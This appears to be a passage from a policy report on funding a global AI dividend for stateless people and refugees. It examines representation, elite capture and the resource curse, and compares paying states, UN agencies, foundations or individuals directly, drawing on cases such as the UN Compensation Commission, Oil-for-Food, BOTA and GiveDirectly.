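The rule on residence excluded a large group who had lost their homes as well as their property. Human Rights Watch's *The Bedoons of Kuwait* (1995) estimated that 150,000 to 180,000 Bidoon were still in Kuwait and another 130,000 to 160,000 were abroad, mostly in Iraq. Some of those abroad had fled the occupation and others had left under pressure afterwards, and Kuwait would not let them return.

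About 41,000 people across Kuwait's two lists appeared to meet the conditions, roughly a quarter of the Bidoon living in Kuwait in 1995. Assuming, for illustration, that a quarter of those abroad would also have qualified without the residence rule, the rule excluded between 32,500 and 40,000 people, more than the 31,715 who were paid. Including them would have cost $81 million to $100 million. The true number may be lower, because some of those abroad may have taken Iraqi nationality before 1996.

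The panel softened the rule by not requiring claimants to prove they had been in Kuwait continuously. This helped people who had travelled, but someone barred from Kuwait could hardly register there in person.

The Governing Council wrote the residence rule, but many people failed it because Kuwait refused to let them return. Iraq was paying, so excluding them saved Kuwait no money. But recognising them as residents would have strengthened their case for coming back.

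Kuwait was still the most practical choice to collect the claims. It had the lists, offices and staff, and filed almost 32,000 claims in four months. The commission limited Kuwait's power by sending inspectors three times and leaving the final decisions to the panel.

But Kuwait's records carried great weight. The panel found that claimants could rarely disprove a record showing that they had gained a nationality before 1996. Kuwait officially regarded the Bidoon as illegal residents, so it had a motive to record them as foreigners. Each claimant also had to authorise Kuwait's claims authority to receive the $2,500 for them.

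Filing claims on behalf of the Bidoon did not oblige Kuwait to accept them as citizens. *Prisoners of the Past*, which Human Rights Watch wrote after the Bidoon protests of 2011, put the number of people still stateless at more than 106,000. Kuwait has since taken citizenship from many others.

### Late claims for Palestinians

Kuwait also expelled Palestinians after the war, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1993* (1993). Palestinians who missed the 1996 deadline were better placed than the Bidoon because the Palestinian Authority could file claims for them. The Authority had submitted about 45,000 late claims by the 30 September 2002 deadline, according to UN News' *UN awards nearly $1 billion for losses arising from Iraq's invasion* (2002).

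Claimants had to show that they had not had "a full and effective opportunity" to file on time. In the first two batches of claims for up to $100,000, the panel decided that 1,289 of 2,656 people met this test, and the council approved awards for 1,242, according to announcements by the UN Compensation Commission. The awards averaged about $19,000, more than seven times the Bidoon's payment. Among larger claims, the panel accepted 273 for review and rejected 1,695, according to a decision by the UN Compensation Commission (2004).

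The Palestinian programme paid for actual losses, but more than half of the claimants in the first two batches received nothing. Almost every Bidoon who managed to file was paid, but they all received the same modest sum. A flat payment is better for an AI dividend, which does not depend on loss.

The Palestinian programme had one safeguard that an AI fund should copy. The Palestinian Authority had to pay claimants within six months of receiving their money and report on the payments within another three months. The report would let the commission see whether the Authority had paid the money, but would not by itself prove that each claimant had received it.

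### Who should speak for them

People who need a representative are best placed to choose one, and displaced people have organised themselves before. Early in 1946, Allied armies and relief agencies recognised the Jewish survivors in Germany's camps as a de facto authority, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and the survivors held a congress that February. But this recognition did not give them a say over the Article 8 money. When the five governments divided it in June, they gave control to outside organisations.

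International agencies can pay individuals well even when they represent them poorly. More than sixty years after the liberation of Auschwitz, the International Organization for Migration, an intergovernmental agency, had paid more than 125,000 victims of the Nazis through two programmes. One of them used money from a $1.25 billion settlement with Swiss banks, and an American court supervised that fund.

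| Who represents people | Consent | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN or intergovernmental agency | Weak unless people can refuse or complain | To governments, and sometimes a court | Good at payments, but slow when governments withhold money |
| Host state | Individuals can sign a form but may have no other choice | Weak, because they cannot vote | Kuwait filed within four months, but nearly nine years after the first deadline |
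| Private claims body | Members agree, but individuals may not | To member organisations and funders | The Claims Conference reached agreement within about a year |
| Elected delegates | Strong if voting is free | To voters | Slow to set up, especially across many countries |
| Randomly chosen delegates | Everyone has an equal chance, but nobody chooses them | Weak, because voters cannot remove them | Quick once a list exists |

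Random selection has not been properly tested in any of these cases, but it suits people who cannot campaign safely. It also makes it harder for a camp leader to decide who serves. But if a fund drew 100 people at random, a community that made up 1% of the list would have a 37% chance of getting no delegate. The fund could prevent this by drawing a set number from each region.

Rohingya make up 40% of the stateless people UNHCR counts, so they could dominate an election in which the largest group won every seat. Reserving some seats for smaller groups would help. Voting would also be dangerous where a government or an armed group punishes people for taking part.

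### Seats on an AI fund's board

If board seats were allotted by population, a board would need about 550 members before stateless people got one. Even on the higher estimate of 15 million, they are fewer than one in 500 people worldwide. The case for giving them seats anyway is that everyone else on the board has a government that can act for them if the fund treats them badly.

Two seats on a board of twenty would let delegates for people without a government raise problems but not stop a bad decision. The delegates should therefore have a veto over changes to three rules: who may enrol, who may see the enrolment data, and what happens to unclaimed money. A wider veto would let two people block the whole fund, and governments would probably refuse to join.

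A council of about 100 enrolled people could choose the two board members. The fund could draw half of the council at random and let people elect the other half wherever voting was safe. Council members would need pay and secure communications, and often a way to take part from home. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that Kuwait let most Bidoon travel abroad only if they agreed never to return. Requiring a delegate under such a rule to attend meetings in Geneva could prevent her from returning home.

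Some people could not take part even then. A Uyghur in Xinjiang who joined the council might put her family in danger, so a UN agency would have to speak for people in her position. The agency should have an automatic duty to claim for them, whereas international organisations in Kuwait could choose whether to claim. It should face no final deadline, and the time limit for any individual claim should start only when that person has had a real chance to make it.

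Host states could help by providing offices and staff, but should not decide who is eligible. If a state allows payments only through its own agencies, the fund could accept this for a trial period under the six-month rule used for Palestinians, and stop if the state fails to report. Enrolled people should be able to take complaints to an independent tribunal. As under Article 8, accepting a payment should not cancel any other claim they have against a government or a company.

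Governments might object that seating delegates for the Rohingya or Sahrawis amounts to recognising a new state. The fund can reduce this risk by having delegates represent the people on its list instead of a nation or a territory. Myanmar would probably object anyway, so no single government should be able to veto the seats.

The fund will need someone to act for these people before it has enrolled enough of them to form a council. Pauley's trustees would be a reasonable temporary choice, provided the founding rules set a date for them to hand over their seats, since they would otherwise have little reason to leave.

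## The resource curse and elite capture

Seats on a fund's board would let stateless people object to bad rules, but the money would still go through intermediaries before it reached them. Oil revenue and foreign aid have moved through similar channels for decades, and economists have measured some of the losses. They agree less about the wider resource curse.

### How a windfall can do harm

Taxes give ordinary people some power over their government. People can hide their income, strike or vote, so rulers who need tax revenue have a reason to offer decent roads and courts in return. A government with enough oil revenue can cut taxes, hire its supporters and pay its police without the public's agreement. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state.

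Oil also makes holding power more valuable, which gives rivals more reason to fight for it. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003), in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse*, cite an estimate by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler that a country without natural resources has a 0.5% chance of civil conflict, compared with 23% for a country whose resources are worth 26% of GDP. The political scientist James Fearon reanalysed the data in 2005 and found the link fragile.

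A third problem is that oil prices can halve within a year. If oil pays for half of a government's budget, such a fall removes a quarter of its income. Governments tend to hire and build during the boom, then borrow or leave projects unfinished when the price drops.

A windfall can also hurt other industries by strengthening the currency, an effect known as Dutch disease after the Netherlands' experience with natural gas. Suppose a factory spends 900 units of local money to make a shirt that sells abroad for $10. At 100 units to the dollar, the shirt brings in 1,000 units and the factory makes a profit of 100. If oil exports push the rate to 85 units, the same shirt brings in 850 and the factory loses 50.

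Finally, people with power over a population can divert money meant for it, which economists call elite capture. Sani Abacha, who ruled Nigeria from 1993 to 1998, embezzled between $2 billion and $4 billion and hid it in bank accounts in at least twelve jurisdictions.

### Oil money in secret accounts

Theft on this scale is hard to measure because the thieves hide the money. Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, in *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, looked for it in confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects figures from banks around the world. The data show how much residents of about 200 countries held in 43 financial centres in each quarter from 1977 to 2010. Seventeen of those centres, including Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, are havens that specialise in secrecy.

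Andersen and colleagues tested whether haven deposits from oil-rich countries rose with the world oil price, compared with deposits from oil-poor countries under similar political systems. They used the price because the rulers under suspicion have much less control over it than over how much oil to pump, which would make a comparison with oil income misleading.

When the oil price doubled, deposits in tax havens from oil-rich autocracies grew by 22%, an increase worth almost 1.5% of those countries' GDP. The price rise increased their GDP by about 10%, so roughly 15% of the windfall went into secret accounts. Oil-rich countries that were not autocracies showed no such increase in deposits.

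The data do not name the account holders, so the claim that the money belonged to rulers and their associates is an inference. Two other findings support it. Haven deposits from autocracies began to rise a few quarters before elections, when rulers had most reason to worry about losing power, and the rise was larger in oil-rich autocracies. Deposits did not detectably rise with income from a broader range of commodities, which governments usually do not control. The 15% is probably too low, because the data count an account owned through a Panamanian shell company as Panamanian.

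### Aid money in secret accounts

Payments from a global AI fund would resemble foreign aid more than oil revenue, since an outside body would send the money and could check what happened to it. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) used the same kind of bank data to study World Bank aid to the 22 countries that depended on it most, each of which received more than 2% of its GDP a year in that aid.

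In a quarter when one of these countries received aid worth 1% of GDP, its residents' haven deposits grew by 3.4%. Those deposits averaged 2.2% of GDP, so the increase was about 0.075% of GDP, or 7.5% of the aid. Deposits in ordinary financial centres such as Germany and France did not rise, and haven deposits had not been rising unusually fast before the aid arrived.

The rate depended heavily on which countries the sample included.

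| World Bank aid as a share of GDP | Countries | Share of aid that apparently reached havens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 46 | About 4%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Above 2% | 22 | 7.5% |
| Above 3% | 7 | About 15% |

Haven deposits rose less when local firms won more of the contracts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if local contractors were moving honest earnings from the World Bank abroad. Deposits also rose more around projects that the World Bank later judged unsatisfactory, although differences of this kind were mostly not statistically significant.

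Officials can profit from aid without diverting it. If a donor pays for a clinic that the government had planned to build, officials can pocket the money the government saved, and auditors of the clinic will find nothing wrong. The same could happen with AI money earmarked for refugees.

The estimates suggest that an AI fund should be most careful in the poorest countries. An equal payment of $43 a year for each person would exceed 3% of GDP in any country that produces less than about $1,430 per person, as Malawi and Madagascar do. If governments received the money and 15% of it went abroad, each person would lose about $6 a year. The 15% estimate comes from only seven countries, and a fund with better controls than the World Bank's might lose less. It also excludes any of the money that officials spend at home on houses and cars.

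### Nigeria's oil

Nigeria earned about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, measured in 1995 prices and after paying the foreign oil companies. Income per person, adjusted for the cost of living, was $1,113 in 1970 and $1,084 in 2000. Over those thirty years the share of people living on less than a dollar a day almost doubled, from about 36% to just under 70%. By 2000 the richest 2% of Nigerians had as much income as the poorest 55%.

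Many economists blamed Dutch disease, because farming shrank from 68% of Nigeria's economy in 1965 to 35% in 1981. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian disagree, partly because they found almost no correlation between the oil price and the country's exchange rate. The currency also weakened for nearly fifteen years from the early 1980s, which should have revived farming and industry, but neither recovered. The two economists think workers left the land mainly because the government used oil money to create jobs in the cities.

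Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian blame waste and corruption for Nigeria's poor economic performance. The country's stock of buildings and machinery tripled between 1973 and 1980, largely with public money, but much of it stood idle. Factories used about 77% of their capacity in 1975 and around 35% by the end of the century. A huge steelworks that the government built at Ajaokuta in the 1970s had not produced any commercial steel by 2003.

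One country's history cannot show what would have happened without oil, so Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian also compared 71 countries. Those that relied more on fuel and mineral exports tended to have weaker legal institutions, and weaker institutions went with slower growth. Growth was about 0.36 percentage points a year lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on natural resources, enough to leave incomes about 10% lower after thirty years. Food and farm exports had no such effect. Once the comparison accounted for institutions, resources did little direct harm to growth and may even have helped it.

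### How strong is the curse?

Other researchers using similar methods have reached different conclusions. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, collected 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of the studies found that natural resources slowed growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found a benefit. Overall support for a resource curse was weak after they adjusted for journals' preference for striking results and for differences in method.

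Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their studies. Havranek and colleagues found that results differed most depending on whether a study let the effect of resources vary with the quality of institutions, held investment constant, and separated types of resource. A study that ignores institutions averages Norway with Nigeria and may find no effect, even if oil helped one and hurt the other. Dauvin and Guerreiro reviewed 1,419 estimates from 69 studies in *The Paradox of Plenty* and concluded that only developing countries suffer from the resource curse.

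Many studies found that oil-rich countries were more likely to stay autocratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing countries with one another can mistake an older difference, such as colonial history, for the effect of oil. They instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian rule. In many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

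Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. Most of the earlier data could not have revealed one, since no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person counted as producers.

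Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the profits. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts, and rulers began to receive the profits directly.

This is a convincing reply to Haber and Menaldo, and it holds for any break year from 1982 to 1990. It does not prove that oil caused the whole gap, because many of the countries that became democratic in those years were in Latin America and eastern Europe, where most had little oil, while many large producers were Gulf monarchies that differed from them in other ways.

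Researchers broadly accept that the harm depends on a country's institutions when the money arrives, and the bank data are good evidence that rulers who face few checks divert part of it. They still dispute whether oil slows growth on average, how often it leads to war, and how much of the democratic gap since 1980 is due to oil.

### What AI payments would do to a receiving country

The choice between paying a government and paying its people would affect some of these dangers much more than others.

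| Danger | If the fund pays the government | If the fund pays people |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need less consent | Likely where the payment is large compared with taxes | Mostly avoided |
| Rivals fight for control | More reason to seize the treasury | Less reason to seize the treasury, more to control lists and payment points |
| Unstable budgets | Likely unless the fund smooths its payments | Households bear the swings instead |
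| Stronger currency | Possible if the government spends the money at home | Possible to a similar degree |
| Insiders divert money | Officials can take it before anyone else sees it | Officials have less access, but people close to recipients can still take it |

Bangladesh's share of an equal global payment would be $7.5 billion, less than 2% of GDP. The government collects only about 8% of GDP in revenue, so paying the money into the budget would increase revenue by roughly a fifth without adding any taxpayers. The effect on the currency would be modest whether or not the money went through the budget, since Bangladeshis working abroad already send home about four times as much.

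The finding that income outside governments' control did not appear in the havens is also indirect evidence for direct payments. It is indirect because a farmer selling coffee usually has land and neighbours who would defend him, while a refugee receiving a dividend may depend on someone else for the land she lives on.

### Capture in the camps

Hundreds of thousands of displaced Somalis live in settlements around Mogadishu, often on private land. Informal managers called gatekeepers give them a plot and sometimes water or protection, then take a share of their aid. Human Rights Watch reported in 2013 that some gatekeepers stopped people from leaving because a full settlement attracted more aid.

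Ten years later, a UN investigation found that displaced people at all 55 sites it covered had lost aid to people with power over them, Reuters reported in September 2023. Landowners, local officials, security forces and aid workers all took part. Some families had to hand over up to half of their cash under threat of eviction, arrest or removal from the aid lists. The European Commission temporarily suspended its funding for the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, in Somalia.

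The World Food Programme was already registering Somalis by their fingerprints, but fingerprinting could not stop a landlord from taking a share of the aid afterwards. If gatekeepers took half of a $43 dividend, the recipient would keep $21.50, but the fund's records would still show a successful payment.

Armed groups may take less aid than the people who deliver it. In 2010 UN monitors estimated that up to half of the World Food Programme's (WFP) food aid in Somalia was diverted. They estimated that local partners and the WFP's local staff took about 30% of the aid, truck companies 10%, and whichever armed group held the area 5% to 10%. The WFP disputed the estimate. Al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled much of southern Somalia, also charged aid agencies for permission to work.

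Leaders of refugee camps have sometimes diverted aid to military use. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, officials and soldiers who had organised the killing fled to Zaire with about a million refugees and took charge of the camps. They controlled the food, claimed rations for people who did not exist, and used the proceeds to rearm. Aid agencies weakened their hold by giving food directly to families, but the leaders still ruled the camps.

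In 2017, the Bangladeshi authorities appointed Rohingya leaders, known as majhis, to help organise the new camps, and refugees have accused some of them of demanding bribes. Armed groups in the camps also kidnap people for ransom, and a family that received its yearly payment on a publicly known date would be an easy target.

UN staff can exploit refugees too. In 2001 UN investigators found that a group including employees of UNHCR's Nairobi office had charged refugees thousands of dollars for resettlement places that were supposed to be free.

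Sending each adult small payments privately, on different days, would leave extortionists less to take at any one time. An independent complaints line would also help if the people who run the camp could not find out who had called. The best protection is being able to leave, because a gatekeeper who takes too much then loses his tenants. A fund cannot give refugees that freedom where the host state confines them to camps, so it should interview a random sample of recipients some weeks after each payment and ask how much of it they were able to keep.

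### Who might capture the fund itself

Companies could shape a fund before it paid anyone. OpenAI says its offer of a stake to the US government is meant to give the public a share of AI's gains. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its proposals as ways to spread prosperity and ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone.

Many observers suspect the offer had another motive. Investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration. At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

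Not every company deserves equal suspicion. Zuckerman discusses Anthropic alongside OpenAI, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was "sitting it out". Axios noted that Anthropic had supported a related idea, investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

According to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, OpenAI has proposed subsidies for energy infrastructure and lighter regulation of some of it, which would help the company. It has also proposed higher taxes on capital gains, which would cost its shareholders money. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has asked for lighter regulation in return for shares, but a stake in the company could lead to lighter regulation whatever OpenAI intended.

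A government that owns shares in AI companies has a conflict of interest when it regulates them, and the sums involved could be large. Suppose a new safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10%. If the company was worth $850 billion and the government owned 5% of it, the government would lose about $4 billion. If the rule cut the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 10%, the loss would be $700 billion, or about $2,000 for each person in the United States. Voters might well oppose such a rule.

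People who disagree about much else share this worry. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports Sanders's aims but warns that ownership would encourage the government to clear away regulations and suppress competition. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* argues from the free-market side that a government shareholder would protect established firms and the well-connected. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests that a stake without control could be beneficial, but only if strict barriers separate the officials who hold the shares from those who regulate the companies.

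A global fund has an advantage here because it has no regulatory power. But its member states regulate AI companies, and their citizens would receive the dividends. If the fund held shares in thousands of companies, as Norway's does, its returns would depend less on any one rule.

Donor governments could also use the fund for their own purposes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that US aid to a country rose by 59% while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, when its vote was most useful to Washington. A fund that relied on yearly gifts from a few governments would face pressure to favour refugees from enemy countries over refugees from allied ones. A fixed formula and funding paid several years in advance would limit this influence.

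The fund's managers would need watching as well. Using leaked conflict-of-interest disclosures, Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed* in December that the head of Britain's Sovereign AI fund still had a financial interest in three start-ups that the fund supports. The interest had been declared, and holding it is not in itself evidence of misconduct. But it is awkward for someone who runs a public fund, and hard to avoid when the people who understand AI companies have often invested in them. A global fund could require its managers to sell such holdings or hand every related decision to someone else.

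Fees are a less visible risk. A charge of 0.1% a year on $7 trillion would come to $7 billion, about eleven times the cost of paying 15 million stateless people $43 each. United Nations supervision would not be enough to prevent abuse, since companies paid kickbacks to Iraq under the UN's Oil-for-Food programme.

### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could do to rich democracies what oil did to Nigeria. They say states and companies invest in ordinary people because those people earn money for them and can threaten their hold on power. Schools raise future tax revenue, and good pay keeps skilled workers from leaving. If AI could do almost all work more cheaply than people, the financial reason would disappear. Governments would rely on taxes from a few AI companies, much as Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue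 from oil.

Drago and Laine expect the second reason to weaken too. An oil state still needs loyal soldiers and clerks, but AI and robots could replace both. They add that AI, unlike oil, will not run out, so rulers would have less reason to develop other industries. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its people might also fall behind one that did not.

Drago and Laine do not think resource wealth always ends badly. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person in recent decades, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which made some rulers buy support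 with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect on a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

Norway avoided the curse because it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Most of today's leading AI companies are in the United States, which also had elections and courts long before AI, so the American case is less like Nigeria's than the analogy implies. However, Drago and Laine point out that freedom has been declining worldwide for many years.

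The comparison also depends on who receives the profits. Private investors own the AI companies, as the seven Western firms once controlled the oil, and Andersen and Ross found no strong sign of a curse in that period. A government that took half of every AI company would be closer to the position of the oil states after 1980. This is a reason to keep the proceeds out of the ordinary budget, especially in a country with weak courts. Leaving the profits with investors would not solve the problem, because very rich companies can still buy political influence.

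The American government still depends heavily on its people's earnings. Personal income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. The $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes for would be only about 7% of the total. The intelligence curse would begin if wages collapsed and AI profits replaced those taxes, so the share of revenue that comes from AI companies is a better warning sign than the companies' size.

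Drago and Laine's remedies are strong democratic institutions and an economy that keeps people productive. A dividend by itself helps with neither, since people who live on it have no work to withhold. Alaskans lost most of what they were due under the state's dividend formula, even though they could vote.

Refugees barred from work are already in much the same position that Drago and Laine fear everyone else will be in. The host state earns little from them and does not need their votes, so it has few selfish reasons to build them schools. Their support comes largely from foreign donors, who can stop paying in any year. Letting them work would give the host state a reason to invest in them, which no dividend can do.

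## Paying people directly or through states

A fund can get money to a stateless refugee by four routes:

- a grant to the host state, which adds her to its own benefits or spends the money on services for her;
- a grant to a UN agency or charity that already works with refugees;
- an independent foundation, which the fund sets up in the country for this purpose alone;
- a transfer straight to her phone, payment card or digital wallet, an app that stores electronic money.

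Direct distribution sends money to a person's phone, card or wallet, although someone must still enrol them and a bank or phone company must carry the payment. A charity or foundation can also pay people by phone, so the main difference between the routes is who can stop the payments.

Supporters of paying people directly argue that less of the money goes missing, cash improves people's lives, the payments are feasible, and they do not weaken the state. The evidence that cash helps is strong, at least for large sums. Whether the other claims hold depends on the country, and in Bangladesh the main problem is feasibility.

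### How much of the money goes missing

Iraq allows a comparison of the state and UN routes within one country. From 1996 to 2003, while Iraq was under sanctions, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let it sell oil and use the proceeds, held in a UN-controlled account, to buy food, medicine and equipment. Saddam Hussein's government ran the programme in the centre and south, while UN agencies delivered the aid in the three northern governorates, which Kurdish parties controlled.

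Under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, Iraq chose its own suppliers, and from 2000 it charged them a fee, usually 10% of the contract. Suppliers could add the fee to their prices, so that the UN account covered it. Iraq also charged oil buyers 10 to 50 cents a barrel outside the UN account. The Independent Inquiry Committee found in *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) that these payments came to $1.8 billion. That was a little under 3% of the $64 billion in oil sales. Iraq's government made far more, about $11 billion, by smuggling oil outside the programme, according to a summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service.

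The harm went beyond the 3% loss. Experts working for the committee concluded that handing out rations had given the government more control over people who needed the food to live. A host state that pays refugees their dividend would gain similar power over them.

The UN agencies in the north distributed food well, and child malnutrition there fell faster once the programme began, but the agencies did badly at unfamiliar work. UNESCO could not build a working chalk factory, and the World Health Organization did not deliver a planned 400-bed hospital. UN-Habitat, which was supposed to house displaced people, did not check its eligibility lists, and local authorities steered the help to their favourites.

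Thieves took about $500,000 in cash from the agencies' offices, but the Independent Inquiry Committee could not estimate the total loss in the north, which had no banking system to leave records. After the 2003 invasion, the agencies also overcharged for winding down contracts, collecting $66 million in fees for work that had cost them about $17.5 million.

Nigeria has twice used the state route for money that Sani Abacha hid in Switzerland. The first return, of about $723 million, went into the national budget in 2005 and 2006, and the World Bank (2017) reviewed the spending only afterwards. The Bank says its review never suggested that much of the money was missing. Balasubramanian and Pacheco (2015), in *Achieving Development Impact with an Inclusive Asset-Return Model*, write that questions remain about how well Nigeria managed the money. Because it went into the general budget, individual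 Nigerians could not know what they were owed.

In 2017, Nigeria, Switzerland and the World Bank agreed that the second return, of $322.5 million, would go to poor households in cash. The Bank and Nigerian campaign groups would monitor the payments. According to the *MANTRA Project Final Report* (2023) by ANEEJ, the group that led the monitoring, the programme paid out $335.9 million, including interest, to about 1.94 million recipients. Each received 10,000 naira every two months, or about $27 at the exchange rate those totals imply.

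Much of the money came late. In Kebbi, Edo, Ondo and Enugu states, trouble with the payment company stopped payments after December 2019, and recipients waited until spring 2022 for the money they were owed. About 88% of the 78,100 people on those states' registers then received it. In Abia state, some recipients alleged that the people paying them kept 500 to 1,000 naira of each payment, or 5% to 10%. Reports from the state suggested that some recipients had chosen to pool savings.

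Monitoring ended when the Abacha money ran out. AFP's *Nigeria's president suspends welfare scheme over scandal* (2024) reported that President Bola Tinubu suspended Nigeria's welfare agency in January 2024 during a corruption scandal. The cash programme stopped too. ICIR's *Tinubu suspends N-Power, school-feeding, others amid corruption probe* reported that investigators said they had recovered about 39.8 billion of the 44.8 billion naira that had allegedly gone missing.

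Kazakhstan shows how an independent foundation can work. American prosecutors alleged that $84 million in a frozen Swiss account was traceable to unlawful payments to senior Kazakh officials in connection with oil and gas deals that an American businessman's company had arranged. Those officials were still in office, so the United States and Switzerland would not return the money directly to the Kazakh government. The three governments agreed to create the BOTA Foundation, which could not pay the Kazakh government. Five of its seven trustees came from Kazakh civil society, and the American and Swiss governments each appointed one.

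BOTA ran from 2009 to 2014 and had $115 million to spend, including interest. It paid cash to 95,000 poor households and funded scholarships and local charities. Nearly 69% of the money went to recipients and 15.6% to overheads, according to Balasubramanian and Pacheco. Both worked at the time for IREX, the American organisation that managed BOTA.

The foundation was expensive to start. IREX's *The BOTA Foundation* (2015) shows that BOTA spent $11.21 to hand out each dollar in 2009 and $0.46 by the end of 2014. Staff in one regional office invented 153 households and collected about $194,000 for them, about 0.3% of the $56 million BOTA paid in cash. BOTA uncovered the fraud through its own checks.

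GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends money to poor people's phones, suffered a much worse fraud in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Recipients normally register their SIM cards with an independent agent. In South Kivu, where the journey to an agent could be dangerous, GiveDirectly let its own staff register the cards. According to GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023), some staff registered cards in recipients' names, kept those cards and put different ones in the recipients' phones. The money then went to the thieves. Accomplices in the call centre and the audit team suppressed complaints from families.

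GiveDirectly concluded that the thieves had taken just under $1.2 million, and about 1,900 families lost their payments. It described the loss as 0.8% of the $144 million it had delivered worldwide in 2022. But Beasley (2023) reported in *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme* that the programme was worth $7 million, so about 17% of its budget was stolen. Some families had borrowed against the money they expected and fell into debt, according to The African Mirror's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*. GiveDirectly restarted the programme in 2024 and promised to repay the families.

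| Programme | Route | Known diversion | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-for-Food, centre and south | State | A little under 3% of oil sales | More government control over people |
| Oil-for-Food, north | UN agencies | About $0.5 million in thefts, no overall estimate | Failed building projects |
| Abacha money, second return | State, with outside monitors | Alleged deductions of 5% to 10% in Abia, no overall estimate | Some payments more than two years late |
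| BOTA | Foundation | About 0.3% of cash payments | High start-up costs |
| GiveDirectly, South Kivu | Phone | About 17% of the programme's budget | Families in debt |

These figures do not show that direct payment always loses less, since the highest known loss rate comes from a direct programme, though partly because phone records made the theft possible to trace. States can also lose far more than the table suggests. The economists Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that Ugandan schools received only 13% of the grants the central government sent them in the early 1990s, and that local officials took most of the rest. The schools' share rose to more than 80% after the government began publishing the amounts in newspapers.

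The Ugandan case suggests that money is safer when people know how much they are owed, and direct payment makes the amount obvious. The Congo fraud lasted for months because complaints went to people involved in it, so a fund should have an organisation outside the programme handle complaints.

### What cash does for recipients

Dennis Egger and four colleagues ran one of the largest trials of cash aid, in rural Kenya. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, and the researchers chose at random which of 653 villages would receive the money. The transfers amounted to more than 15% of the local economy over a year.

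The results, published in 2022, showed that recipients spent more and owned more. Neighbours who received nothing also spent more, because recipients bought from local businesses. Prices rose by only about 0.1%, and each dollar of aid added about $2.50 to local income. Prices could rise more in a closed camp, where traders cannot easily bring in more goods.

A second Kenyan trial tests how the timing of payments matters. Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues compared 295 villages. Adults in 44 villages receive about 75 cents a day for twelve years. Adults in 80 others received the same daily amount for two years, and adults in 71 received the two-year total as a lump sum. The remaining 100 villages received nothing.

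Early results from 2023 showed no overall fall in work, though people moved from wage work to self-employment. People who received a lump sum or expected twelve years of payments started more businesses than those who received payments for only two years. Many in the twelve-year group pooled their money in savings clubs, whose members take turns collecting the whole pot. An AI fund could also give people a large sum at once by paying several years' dividends in advance. The fund should do this itself so that recipients do not have to sell future payments to a lender.

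Cash has also helped refugees. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to refugee households in Uganda's Kiryandongo settlement, where most people had fled South Sudan. A randomised evaluation during the pandemic found that the cash improved recipients' finances and mental wellbeing while food aid was shrinking. In Kampala, another trial gave small grants to Ugandan business owners and told them the money was part of a programme that also helped refugees. These owners became more willing to let refugees live and work in Uganda. This supports paying the villages around a camp as well as the refugees in it.

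The benefits may not last once the money stops. Onur Altındağ and Stephen O'Connell studied Syrian refugees in Lebanon who received $175 a month for a year. The families ate better and their children were better off during that year, but most of the gains disappeared within months of the last payment.

All these payments were far larger than a first AI dividend would be. At $43 a year, a person would need 23 years to receive $1,000. The Nigerian payments are closer in size. At $27 every two months, they come to $163 a year for a household, while a family of five would receive $215 a year from the dividend.

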